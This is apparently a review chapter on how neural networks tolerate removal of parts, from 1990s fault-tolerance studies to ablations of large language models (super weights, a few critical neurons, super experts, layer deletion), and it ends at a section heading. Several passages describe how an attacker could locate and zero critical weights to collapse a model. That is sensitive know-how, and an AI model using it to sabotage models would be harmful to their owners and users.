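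## Removal experiments on small networks and image classifiers

Around 1990, researchers disagreed about how well neural networks tolerate the loss of parts. By the late 1980s, many engineers assumed that networks degrade gracefully, because brains lose neurons without obvious harm and a trained network also spreads what it has learned over many parts. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) review the conflicting claims in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*. Moore argued in 1989 that neural computers would need high-quality components because they would have so many. Mozer and Smolensky had shown in 1988 that units could be removed from a network without harming it, and Tai reported in 1990 that Hopfield networks, which store and recall patterns, tolerate losses of up to 40%. The disagreement is partly about method, since Mozer and Smolensky removed the least relevant units, which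 is closer to pruning than to failure.

At about the same time, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci, in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, pointed out that much of the evidence was anecdotal and tried a harsher test. CMAC, a type of network that engineers used to control robot arms, works much like a lookup table. Each input switches on a small, fixed number of weights, and their sum is the output. Carter and colleagues trained a CMAC with 250 weights to reproduce a sine wave, then set weights to zero, starting with the largest. Losing a single weight could multiply the average error by ten. The average error had started at only about 0.001, but the damage fell on a narrow range of inputs, where the error was much larger than the average.

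Spreading each answer over 16 weights instead of 4 reduced the harm from losing a weight, but increased the harm from a weight stuck at its maximum value, because the faulty weight then affected more inputs. Calling a network fault tolerant therefore meant little without specifying the type of fault. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* reports that the tolerance of Hopfield networks also depends heavily on the type of fault, as well as on the stored information. Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued that feed-forward networks aren't intrinsically fault tolerant.

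Kulakov and colleagues also ran their own test on a network of 2,000 neurons that had learned 20 pairs of patterns. It gave the right output 90% of the time with 2% of its neurons faulty, 60% with 5% faulty and 50% with 10% faulty. They call this decline "in some sense graceful", and the curve has no sudden drop, but a network that is wrong 40% of the time with 5% of its neurons faulty would be too unreliable for most users.

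The old belief that neural networks degrade gracefully persists. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation* (2025) states as a theorem that each further failure causes only a small loss in a network trained with dropout. Its test network had two hidden layers of ten neurons each, so losing one neuron removes a tenth of a layer.

### AlexNet, one layer at a time

In 2017, Cheney and colleagues ran a much larger test on AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three dense ones, in which every neuron is linked to every neuron in the previous layer. A neuron in a convolutional layer is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image to detect one pattern. Deleting one of its links therefore changes the result at every position in the image.

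Cheney and colleagues randomly damaged a trained AlexNet one layer at a time, with three to five repeats and no retraining. They had first tried damaging all layers at once, but the layers differed too much for that to be informative. The table gives top-5 accuracy after a layer loses half its links. The intact network scores 0.791.

| Convolutional layer | Weights in the layer | Top-5 accuracy | Share of accuracy lost |
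|---|---|---|---|
| first | 34,848 | 0.269 | 66% |
| second | 307,200 | 0.607 | 23% |
| third to fifth | 442,000 to 885,000 each | at least 0.708 | at most 10.5% |

Removing more than 70% of the links from any one layer after the second reduced the network's accuracy by less than 30%. Removing the same share from the first layer left accuracy close to chance.

Removing whole filters reduced accuracy more than removing the same share of links at almost every level of damage. Removing 30% of the first layer's filters eliminated over 70% of the accuracy, and removing 50% eliminated over 95%. In the other convolutional layers, accuracy fell almost linearly as filters were removed, whereas removing links at random did little harm at first and much more later. Cheney and colleagues suggest that each filter detects a feature that no other filter fully duplicates. A filter that has lost some of its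 links can still detect its feature, but less well.

Cheney and colleagues think the first layer may be so fragile because it receives only pixels and lacks the redundant inputs that later layers receive. They doubt that its fragility comes only from its errors passing through every later layer, because the third, fourth and fifth layers are about equally robust.

The first layer is also much smaller than the third, which the percentages don't show. Deleting 30% of the first layer's links removed about 10,500 weights and did more harm than deleting 70% of the third layer's, which removed about 619,000. An attacker who can change only a limited number of weights would start with the first layer. Random memory faults would mostly hit other layers, since the first layer holds less than 0.1% of AlexNet's 61 million weights and the first two dense layers hold 89%.

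Those two dense layers were also the most resistant to damage. The network lost less than 5% of its accuracy when up to 80% of the links into either one were removed. Cheney and colleagues credit dropout, but they had no AlexNet trained without it for comparison, and the dense layers also have by far the most weights, so redundancy could also explain the result. They tested a second classifier, the 16-layer VGG-16, only by adding random noise to its weights, without removing any. The later layers were again less affected than most of the early ones, although the second layer was surprisingly resistant.

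### Single neurons and whole layers

Random removal averages over parts that may differ greatly in importance. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a very small network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. It got 94.6% of the test images right. They then removed each of the 20 first-layer neurons in turn. Removing the most important one lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network could no longer recognise most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Four others hardly mattered; removing one of these lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing another neuron lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but made the network slightly better at recognising 5s.

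Removing some pairs of neurons did more damage than the combined damage from removing each one separately. In one case, more than half of the 6s were still classified correctly after the removal of either neuron and were misclassified only when both were gone, so each neuron had been acting as a backup for the other. Meyes and colleagues also found that the neurons whose incoming weights had changed most during training tended to be the most important, and the pattern held on average across 20 more networks. The correlation is far from perfect, but it could help someone who has read the weights choose targets without running the network.

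Meyes and colleagues then tested VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16 that works on the same 1,000 classes as AlexNet. Its most fragile layers were late ones, apparently the 11th and 15th of its 16 convolutional layers. This differs from the AlexNet result, but so did the method. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters, which probably removes a filter together with its backups, while Cheney and colleagues chose filters at random. The AlexNet result alone isn't enough to conclude that the first layer is always the one to protect.

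Retraining also repaired most of the damage. After VGG-19 lost 25% of the filters in either fragile layer, one more pass through the training data brought its top-5 accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. Even with about 80% gone after repeated rounds of damage and retraining, its accuracy was less than four points below the original.

Removing an entire layer barely affects some designs. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two kinds of image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was a 15-layer version of VGG, where each layer takes its input only from the layer before. Deleting any one of its layers reduced its accuracy to chance. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) gives the resulting error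 as around 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

The other was a residual network with 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks. Each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

If block $i$ is removed, $f_i$ becomes zero and $y_{i-1}$ passes unchanged to the next block. Veit and colleagues removed the blocks one at a time and saw no noticeable change in performance, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that shrink the image. They had not used dropout of whole layers in training, so the network had not been trained to work with missing blocks. Removing more blocks at random raised the error smoothly, and with ten of the 54 gone it was still only about 20%.

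Veit and colleagues explain this by counting routes. A signal can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks provide $2^{54}$ routes. Each deletion halves the number, so ten deletions leave about one route in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a slip), which is still $2^{44}$. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* instead proposes that successive blocks refine the same rough estimate. Skipping a block then gives the next one a slightly rougher estimate in a familiar form, whereas removing a layer from VGG gives the next layer a kind of input it never received in training. In both explanations, the addition in the formula provides the protection, and transformers update their running state by the same kind of addition. Veit and colleagues tried deleting every block individually, so their single-block result covers the worst case, but they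 didn't search for the most harmful combination of ten.

### A sparse network and three orders of removal

In February 2026, Sulyok and colleagues compared random and targeted removal in the same networks. These networks have the same dimensions as the sparse example in the path calculation above, with 784 inputs, three layers of 1,000 neurons, and 1% of the possible links between these layers (27,840 links). A final layer of ten neurons, each linked to every neuron in the third layer, gives the answer.

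The links start out in random places. After each pass through the training data, the program deletes a fraction of the weakest links and adds the same number of new ones elsewhere. Sulyok and colleagues tried two rules for placing the new links. Random regrowth, a method from *Scalable training of artificial neural networks with adaptive sparse connectivity* by Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues, puts them anywhere. The other rule, CH3L3, puts them where the existing pattern suggests a link is most likely to be missing, which tends to fill in clusters that are already dense. CH3L3 networks learned faster, but both kinds ended up about equally accurate on all four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST) and handwritten letters (EMNIST Letters).

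Sulyok and colleagues then removed links from the finished networks in three orders, without retraining, and averaged the accuracy over 32 networks. With random removal, accuracy declined steadily and reached its minimum when about 80% of the links were gone. With the weakest links removed first, accuracy fell little until about 80% were gone, then dropped steeply. With the strongest links removed first, accuracy reached its minimum almost at once, after the removal of 1% to 5% of links according to the paper's results section, but 3% to 10% according to its discussion. One per cent of the links in the sparse layers is about 280.

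The regrowth rule mattered much less than the order of removal. Networks with random regrowth were more robust on every dataset when the weakest links were removed first. CH3L3 networks were slightly more robust to random removal on three of the four, and neither rule gave consistent protection when the strongest links were removed first. Sulyok and colleagues think these differences arise because random regrowth leaves more links of medium to fairly large weight. More strength then remains after the weak links are removed, but a random deletion is also more likely to hit an important link. Their explanation is qualitative, and they didn't test it separately.

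On a later poster, Sulyok and colleagues add CIFAR-10, placing the convolutional part of VGG-16 before the sparse layers. Removing the strongest links first was again catastrophic in every configuration. In a workshop abstract, they nevertheless call the networks "remarkably robust" and say that they decline gracefully when the weakest links are removed first, though neither hardware faults nor attackers would remove links in that order.

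### Accuracy fails before connection does

The path calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the network was still connected at each of these points. Applying it to links removed by weight requires assuming that a link's strength is unrelated to its position.

| Links removed | Neurons still reached from the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, at random | about 79% in each layer | at its minimum |
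| 80%, weakest first | about 79% in each layer | slightly reduced |
| 10%, strongest first | more than 99.9% in each layer | at its minimum |

Removing 80% of the links at random leaves as many links as removing the weakest 80% and, on this assumption, as many connected neurons. But the network fails after the random removal and works almost normally after the weakest links are removed. The network in the last row has also failed, although almost all of it is still connected.

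Trained networks don't keep their links in random places, so the real shares will differ somewhat. Mocanu and colleagues report that their method turns a random network into a scale-free one, with a few highly connected hubs, and CH3L3 concentrates links in clusters. Sulyok and colleagues didn't measure how many neurons were still connected, but the table would have to be badly wrong for a loss of connection to explain the collapse in its last row.

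The total weight lost is also a poor guide to the damage. Sulyok and colleagues found that the number of links falls off roughly exponentially as weight increases. In an exact exponential distribution, the weakest 80% of links hold 48% of the total weight and the strongest 5% hold 20%. These networks can therefore lose almost half their weight from weak links with little harm, but losing about a fifth from the strongest links may destroy them. With so few links per neuron, the strong ones probably determine which neurons switch on, so removing them gives the next layer input from the wrong set of neurons.

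### Small-world and scale-free networks

Network science suggests that networks with hubs tolerate random failures especially well. Boccato, Ferrante and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond multilayer perceptrons*, tested this on working neural networks. They compared an ordinary layered network with one hidden layer to scale-free, random and small-world networks. In small-world networks, neurons form tight clusters joined by a few shortcuts. Each network had 128 neurons and 732 links and learned to sort points on a curved surface into three classes.

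Boccato and colleagues then silenced up to half of the neurons at random and averaged the results over 15 networks of each kind. The ordinary layered network held up best. The irregular networks (scale-free, random and small-world) did worse, with no clear difference between them, so the hubs in the scale-free networks gave no visible advantage. But the irregular networks had been more accurate on the hardest versions of the task. Boccato and colleagues speculate that the neurons of the layered network all contribute about equally, while some neurons in the irregular networks become highly specialised. Depth may also be a reason, because an error in the layered network's single hidden layer goes straight to the output, while an error in an irregular network can pass through a long chain of other neurons first.

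The curves may make all of the networks look more robust than they are. Boccato and colleagues silenced neurons with a standard dropout function, which by default also enlarges the surviving signals to make up for the missing ones. This would not happen in a real failure. They also never deliberately removed the hubs, which network science predicts would do the most harm.

### What small image tasks can show

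Training and damaging small networks takes little compute, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and sometimes try every possible single removal. Such experiments can refute the general claim that neural networks always degrade gracefully. Sulyok and colleagues' strongest-first curves contradict it, and so does a digit classifier that loses nearly half its accuracy when one neuron is removed.

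Small experiments are much less useful for predicting how much damage another network can take. The tolerable loss ranged from 80% of the links into a dense AlexNet layer down to a few per cent of the strongest links in sparse networks. Those sparse networks may be an extreme case, since training had already limited them to 1% of the possible links. Timpl et al. (2022), in *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, made networks sparser while widening and deepening them to keep their capacity the same. Up to a point, the sparse networks withstood changes to their weights at least as well as dense ones, but at very high sparsity both accuracy and robustness fell because too few links joined the layers. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, since random faults also ruined Dangarikar and Merkel's unpruned digit classifier.

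None of these experiments included a search for the most harmful combination of neurons or links. A better attack might do the same damage to a sparse network by removing fewer links, so the strongest-first curve is an upper limit on what the network can withstand from an attacker.

It is also unclear how the results change with network size. Kulakov and colleagues consider their 2,000 neurons indicative of large networks, but *The Faulty Behavior of Feedforward Neural Networks with Hard-Limiting Activation Fuction* reports that, among networks whose neurons are either on or off, larger ones were less tolerant of the same percentage of faulty links.

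## Removal experiments on large language models

Large language models have billions of weights, and removing a few at random usually does little harm. But in many models, removing a handful of well-chosen neurons is enough to turn fluent text into gibberish, and in some, removing one particular weight is enough. These experiments require access to the weights, so all the models tested are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

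### One weight in Llama-7B

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights. The weight is in the down-projection of an early layer and isn't the largest in the model. For comparison, they kept it and removed the 7,000 largest other weights instead.

| Measure | Intact | One weight removed | 7,000 others removed |
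|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 73.5% | 0.5% | 69.9% |
| Choosing the better of two practical solutions | 78.7% | 59.9% | 78.5% |
| Average of seven tests, including these two | 70.1% | 35.1% | 69.2% |

The average of 35.1%, about half the intact model's score, overstates how much ability survived, because six of the seven tests are multiple choice and guessing would give an average of about 29%. The model got almost nothing right in the only test without answer options.

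To find what they call a super weight, Yu and colleagues feed the model a single prompt and record the largest input and output values of the down-projection matrix in each layer. In Llama-7B, both values spike in the same layer. Each weight in the matrix connects one input position to one output position, so the positions of the two spikes identify the weight. They set it to zero and repeat the search until the spikes have mostly disappeared. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, has the most, with six.

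The damaged models' predictions shift toward very common words and punctuation. When the prompt is "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

### The largest weights are often the wrong ones

In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test on five models, using the published locations of the super weights. Perplexity rose enormously in all five. It went from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini and from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B, while for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B the calculation returned infinity. Accuracy on a four-choice science test, where guessing would give about 25%, fell to between 25% and 34% in every model except OLMo-7B.

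Subramanian and colleagues then tried five other models, but chose which weights to remove by size alone. Removing the two largest down-projection weights changed perplexity by less than 0.2% and accuracy on the science test by less than half a percentage point in every model. They conclude that the super weight phenomenon is not universal.

The experiment can't establish that, because the selection rule changed along with the models. Llama-7B's super weight isn't its largest weight either, so the same rule could have missed it. Experiments from 2025 had already found critical parts in at least two of the five models:

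- In Llama-3.2-1B, Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, located four weights by their activation spikes, as Yu and colleagues had done. With these set to zero, the model answered a simple equation with an endlessly repeated fragment of a word. After random removals, it still solved the equation.
- In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, Qin and colleagues silenced 11 neurons and raised perplexity from 12.4 to 401.

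The instruction-trained version of a third model, Llama-3.2-3B, also breaks down. Qin and colleagues raised that version's perplexity from 13.4 to 379,000 by silencing four neurons. The size test alone doesn't settle the question for the remaining two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

Removing the largest weights first severely damaged the sparse image classifiers of the previous section, but it can leave these language models unharmed. An experimenter who deletes the largest weights and sees no damage has therefore learned little about how the model would fare against a better-informed attacker.

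An attacker could often work out in advance where a model's critical weights are. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found nine weights that produced the largest spikes every time. Further training also tends to leave the critical weights in place. Yu and colleagues found them in the same locations in the chat versions of models as in the originals. Su and colleagues identified two critical weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images and was built from Llama 2 7B. One has the same coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published for Llama 2 7B.

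### A few neurons acting together

In October 2025, Qin and colleagues carried out the broadest search, covering 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They silenced neurons in order of their noise-based ranking until perplexity rose at least tenfold, then measured the damage on other texts.

The best illustration is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which collapses when three neurons are silenced. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one neuron silenced and 46% with two, which still made it the top answer. With all three silenced, the probability fell to 0.0005%, more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher, and the model output a row of backslashes.

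Three neurons were enough in six of the 21 models, and half of the models needed five or fewer. Others needed many more, as the results on Wikipedia text show:

| Model | Neurons silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | $6\times10^{21}$ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
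| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Model size doesn't reliably predict fragility. The smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models both collapsed after losing three neurons, while the 32-billion-parameter model had to lose 45. The severity of collapse also varies hugely. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only just passed the tenfold threshold, and when Qin and colleagues raised the threshold to a hundredfold, their search found no sufficient set among its 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. Either the model is sturdier or the ranking works badly on it. The counts for all the models are upper limits, because a smaller sufficient set could exist that isn't at the top of the ranking.

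The neurons in these sets do most of their damage jointly. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the search found four neurons. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of them:

| Neurons silenced | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 17.9 |
| any one | 18.5 |
| any two | 19.7 |
| any three | 24.9 |
| all four | 1,585,571 |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore make both models look safe, and an accidental fault in one of the four neurons would probably go unnoticed. Performance barely changes until the last of the four is lost and then drops sharply, which is the opposite of graceful degradation. The pairs of backup neurons in the small digit classifier behaved similarly, but the drop there was far less steep.

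In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, silencing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. Silencing 1,000 neurons chosen by the size of their outputs, or by how steeply the loss depends on them, also did far less damage than silencing the few neurons from the noise-based ranking.

Nearly all the critical neurons were in down-projections, mostly in the first or last layers. Silencing the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in other parts of the feed-forward blocks multiplied perplexity by 17 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and by 37 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Qin and colleagues describe this damage as mild, but it would count as collapse by their own tenfold rule. Silencing just four critical neurons, however, resulted in perplexity hundreds or thousands of times higher than this.

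They also tried weakening or reversing the critical neurons instead of silencing them. The results for the seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are surprising:

| Output of the seven neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| normal | 5.54 |
| halved | 6.09 |
| cut to 30% | 2,194 |
| silenced | 3,850,230 |
| reversed in sign | 25.8 |
| five times too large | 1,296 |

Halving the output of these neurons barely affected the model. Silencing them did much more damage than reversing their signal, so the table shows that a crash isn't always milder than a wrong value. This doesn't contradict the theorems on failing neurons, which treat wrong values as the greater danger, because those theorems concern the worst possible wrong value and Qin and colleagues tried only a few.

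The same neurons matter in related models. Silencing the seven neurons from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the older Llama-3-70B raised its perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million. An attacker may therefore be able to find the weak points of a company's privately adapted model by studying the public model it came from.

Some models that handle images as well as text are just as fragile. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B collapsed after losing four or five neurons in its language part. Removing five neurons at the gate projection caused a collapse for all ten kinds of object in the test images, and the damaged model produced only end-of-sentence tokens. InstructBLIP, a model of about the same size, collapsed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. The two experiments ranked neurons differently,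 one by the size of their outputs and the other by gradients as well, so part of the gap may come from the ranking method. Silencing neurons in the vision parts damaged the models' understanding of images but didn't cause a general collapse.

### Three experts out of 6,144

Mixture-of-experts models seem better protected because each token uses only a few of their experts. Su and colleagues tested this on several models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts. They looked for what they call super experts, which are experts in the early layers whose down-projection produces extremely large outputs. These outputs create the massive activations that later layers depend on. Only three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B qualified, one in each of three consecutive layers.

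The researchers removed an expert by making the model skip it whenever the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts, selected it. In one control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts from anywhere in the model. In the other, they removed randomly chosen experts from the same layers as the super experts.

| Model | Experts removed | Intact score | Super experts removed | Random experts removed | Random, same layers |
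|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 67.68 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 | 60.18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 70.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 | 68.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 | 75.51 |

Scores in the first three rows are averages over nine tests, mostly multiple choice. Those in the last two are averages over tests with harder problems in science, mathematics and programming, which the models solve by first writing out a long chain of reasoning. On two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to zero, from 79% on one set and 66% on the other. On easier competition problems, both damaged models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit.

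Averaging over random removals is a poor way to estimate the worst case. A random choice of three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B has only about a 0.15% chance of including any of the super experts, so five random runs would almost certainly miss them all. The same-layer control is more informative because it shows that the layers themselves don't explain the damage. Output size can't be the whole explanation either, because three experts in the model's last layer also produce unusually large outputs, and removing them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

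The controls for DeepSeek-R1 are weaker than they look. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token, while the router sends each token to only a few of the other experts. Each layer has one shared expert among more than 250, so a random draw will rarely include any. Removing five other shared experts would have been a fairer comparison. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B also collapsed, even though it has no shared experts.

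*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports less alarming results for another model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Working on one layer at a time, the experiment removed the seven most influential of the eight experts in use for each token. At five of the six layers tested, this raised average perplexity by only 2% to 9%. At the last layer the increase was 54%, and it came from a minority of tokens that were very badly affected. But the experiment removed different experts for different tokens, and it skipped the layers just after the first two, where two of Qwen3's three super experts are. The results therefore don't rule out a fixed expert that the model can't lose.

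A mixture-of-experts model can also depend on a handful of weights. Su and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, zeroing one weight in each of the three super experts was enough to make the model repeat itself. The only comparison across several such models comes from a company blog. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found suspicious activation spikes in all four models tested, but only Qwen3 stopped writing coherently when the corresponding weights were zeroed. Wesel suggests that training spreads the work more evenly in most mixture-of-experts models, but the post doesn't test this. The spikes in the other three models also remained after the removals, so the search may have missed the weights that cause them.

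Newer model designs may also change how models respond to removal. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Qwen3-Next uses a modified form of attention partly to prevent this kind of collapse, but only a removal experiment could show whether it works.

### Deleting whole layers

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B contains over 200 million weights, yet deleting an entire layer from a language model often does less visible harm than zeroing one super weight does in Llama-7B. Engineers have therefore tried to shrink language models by removing layers, and their experiments also test how the models respond to structural damage.

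How much a layer seems to matter depends on how the experimenter scores the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the reduced models on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many subjects. They scored the exam in three ways. Two used the probabilities the model assigns to given text, and by those measures only the first few layers were critical. The third required the model to write its answer, and removing middle or late layers then caused substantial losses too.

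Performance on mathematics is especially sensitive to removals. Song and colleagues found that removing certain single layers from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by more than 50 percentage points. In one late layer, silencing particular attention heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while most heads in that layer had little effect.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some layers were nearly redundant, including several early ones in Qwen2.5-7B and some late ones in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing others made the models much worse at mathematics and programming but left their ability to summarise text mostly intact. The location of the fragile layers varied between models, as it had in the image classifiers.

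Some removals ruined Qwen's and Llama's mathematics but left their writing largely normal, so garbled text doesn't fully explain the losses. To test arithmetic separately from writing, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama made even these answers worse, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic. Removing one layer of Qwen sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in its code.

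Larger cuts are hard to repair. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers and trained the remaining network on answers written by the intact model. The pruned Llama regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. In a separate experiment, they trained pruned models specifically on GSM8K problems:

| Model | Intact | After removing layers | Best score after retraining |
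|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

The image classifier VGG-19 recovered almost completely after losing a quarter of the filters in one layer. The comparison with language models is loose because removing a quarter of all layers is much more drastic, and because Shrestha and colleagues deliberately limited the computing power for most of their repairs. They don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

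These results only partly match those for the 110-layer residual network, where removing almost any single block caused no noticeable loss. Like that network, transformers add each layer's output to a running state, which probably helps them keep working after many deletions. But the residual network only had to sort images into ten classes. Most layers of a language model also look dispensable in tests where it picks an answer from a short list. The differences appear when it has to work something out in writing.

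### The same damage, measured differently

Perplexity and test scores can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a damaged model still works:

| Model and damage | Perplexity | Multiple choice, scored by probability | Written answers to hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B without two weights | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B without three experts | 8.70 → 59.9 | 77.8% → 56.0% | 69.4% → 4.0% |
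| DeepSeek-R1 without ten experts | 3.33 → 5.18 | not tested | 75.6% → 1.8% |

OLMo-7B's perplexity rises about 4,400-fold, but its multiple-choice score falls by less than 13 points. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rises by a factor of less than 1.6, but it can no longer solve any hard problems. By Qin and colleagues' tenfold rule, neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Qwen3-30B-A3B would count as collapsed.

The Qwen3 row is the most useful because the model and the damage are the same throughout. The damaged model still scores more than twice what guessing would give on the four-choice exam, but it gets almost everything wrong when it has to reason in writing.

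A modest rise in perplexity can hide a severe failure because researchers calculate it on text the model didn't write. DeepSeek-R1's increase means that the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell from about 30% to 19%. Each of these predictions starts from the correct text, even if the model would have written something else. When the model writes its own answer, each mistake becomes part of the input for the next prediction. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of derailing the answer, a five-token reply will go wrong about 0.5% of the time, but a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long will almost never succeed.

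Multiple-choice tests scored by probability can also hide damage, because the right option may still rank highest. Wesel found that Qwen3 without its critical weights still scored above chance on MMLU, even though its chat replies were gibberish. The damaged model evidently retained some relevant knowledge.

A score of zero can be misleading too. After Qin and colleagues silenced the critical neurons in three large models, all three scored exactly zero on seven tests. Two of the tests were multiple choice, one with up to ten options and the other with four, so random guessing should have earned some points. The models scored zero because they no longer produced answers that the marking program could accept. That made them useless in practice, but it doesn't show that they had lost all their knowledge.

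The best single check on whether a damaged model is still usable is to have it write answers long enough for errors to build up. Even good answers would not show that the model's trained safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, is intact. Earlier studies cited in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* found that removing parts of a model can weaken that behaviour.

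## Why a few parts of a language model matter so much

Deleting one weight can ruin Llama-7B, and deleting three experts can ruin Qwen3-30B-A3B. The leading explanation is that both deletions break a chain of events that starts in an early feed-forward block. The block writes an enormous number, called a massive activation, into the running state of the first token. Later layers carry this number forward, and normalisation turns the first token's state into a nearly constant signal. Attention heads then put most of their attention on that token when no other token is relevant, which makes it an attention sink. There is good evidence for each step, but researchers disagree about how closely the sinks depend on the massive activations, and it is unclear which broken step causes most of the harm.

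### How the first token gets an enormous value

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the chain through seven Llama and Qwen models and found that one or two early blocks introduce the massive activations in each. The feed-forward block responsible is in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the fourth layer of Llama 2 13B. Yu and colleagues had already found the super weights of both models in the same blocks.

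In these models, a feed-forward block expands the running state with two different matrices and multiplies the two results entry by entry before the down-projection. In the blocks that create massive activations, the important rows of the two expanding matrices point in nearly the same direction, so multiplying the results is almost the same as squaring one of them. The output at entry $k$ of the running state is roughly

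$$\text{output}_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the token's normalised state, $s$ is a direction of length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large amplification factor. A state that points exactly along $s$ produces 100 times as much output as one with only a tenth of its length in that direction. The affected entries all share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions.

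The amplification is so large partly because the down-projection contains a few abnormally large weights. According to Yu and colleagues, a massive activation is approximately the product of one large input and one super weight, so deleting that weight can remove most of the activation. If a model has critical weights in several layers, they often write to the same entry. All four super weights of OLMo-7B write to entry 269, and the critical weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts all write to entry 940.

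The first token triggers this amplifier because of its position. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's attention output contains no information from other tokens. For later tokens, the heads average information from several tokens, and some of it cancels out. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that the output of the first attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B had an average length of 0.87 at the first token and 0.59 at the 65th. The next feed-forward blocks amplify this modest difference.

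Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in a text. Sun and colleagues tried every token in each model's vocabulary in that position, and at least 98.4% of them did so. Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations later in a text, because some early heads make these tokens attend mainly to themselves. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Su and colleagues found that the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token but spreads its scores more evenly for ordinary tokens.

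### From a large number to a constant signal

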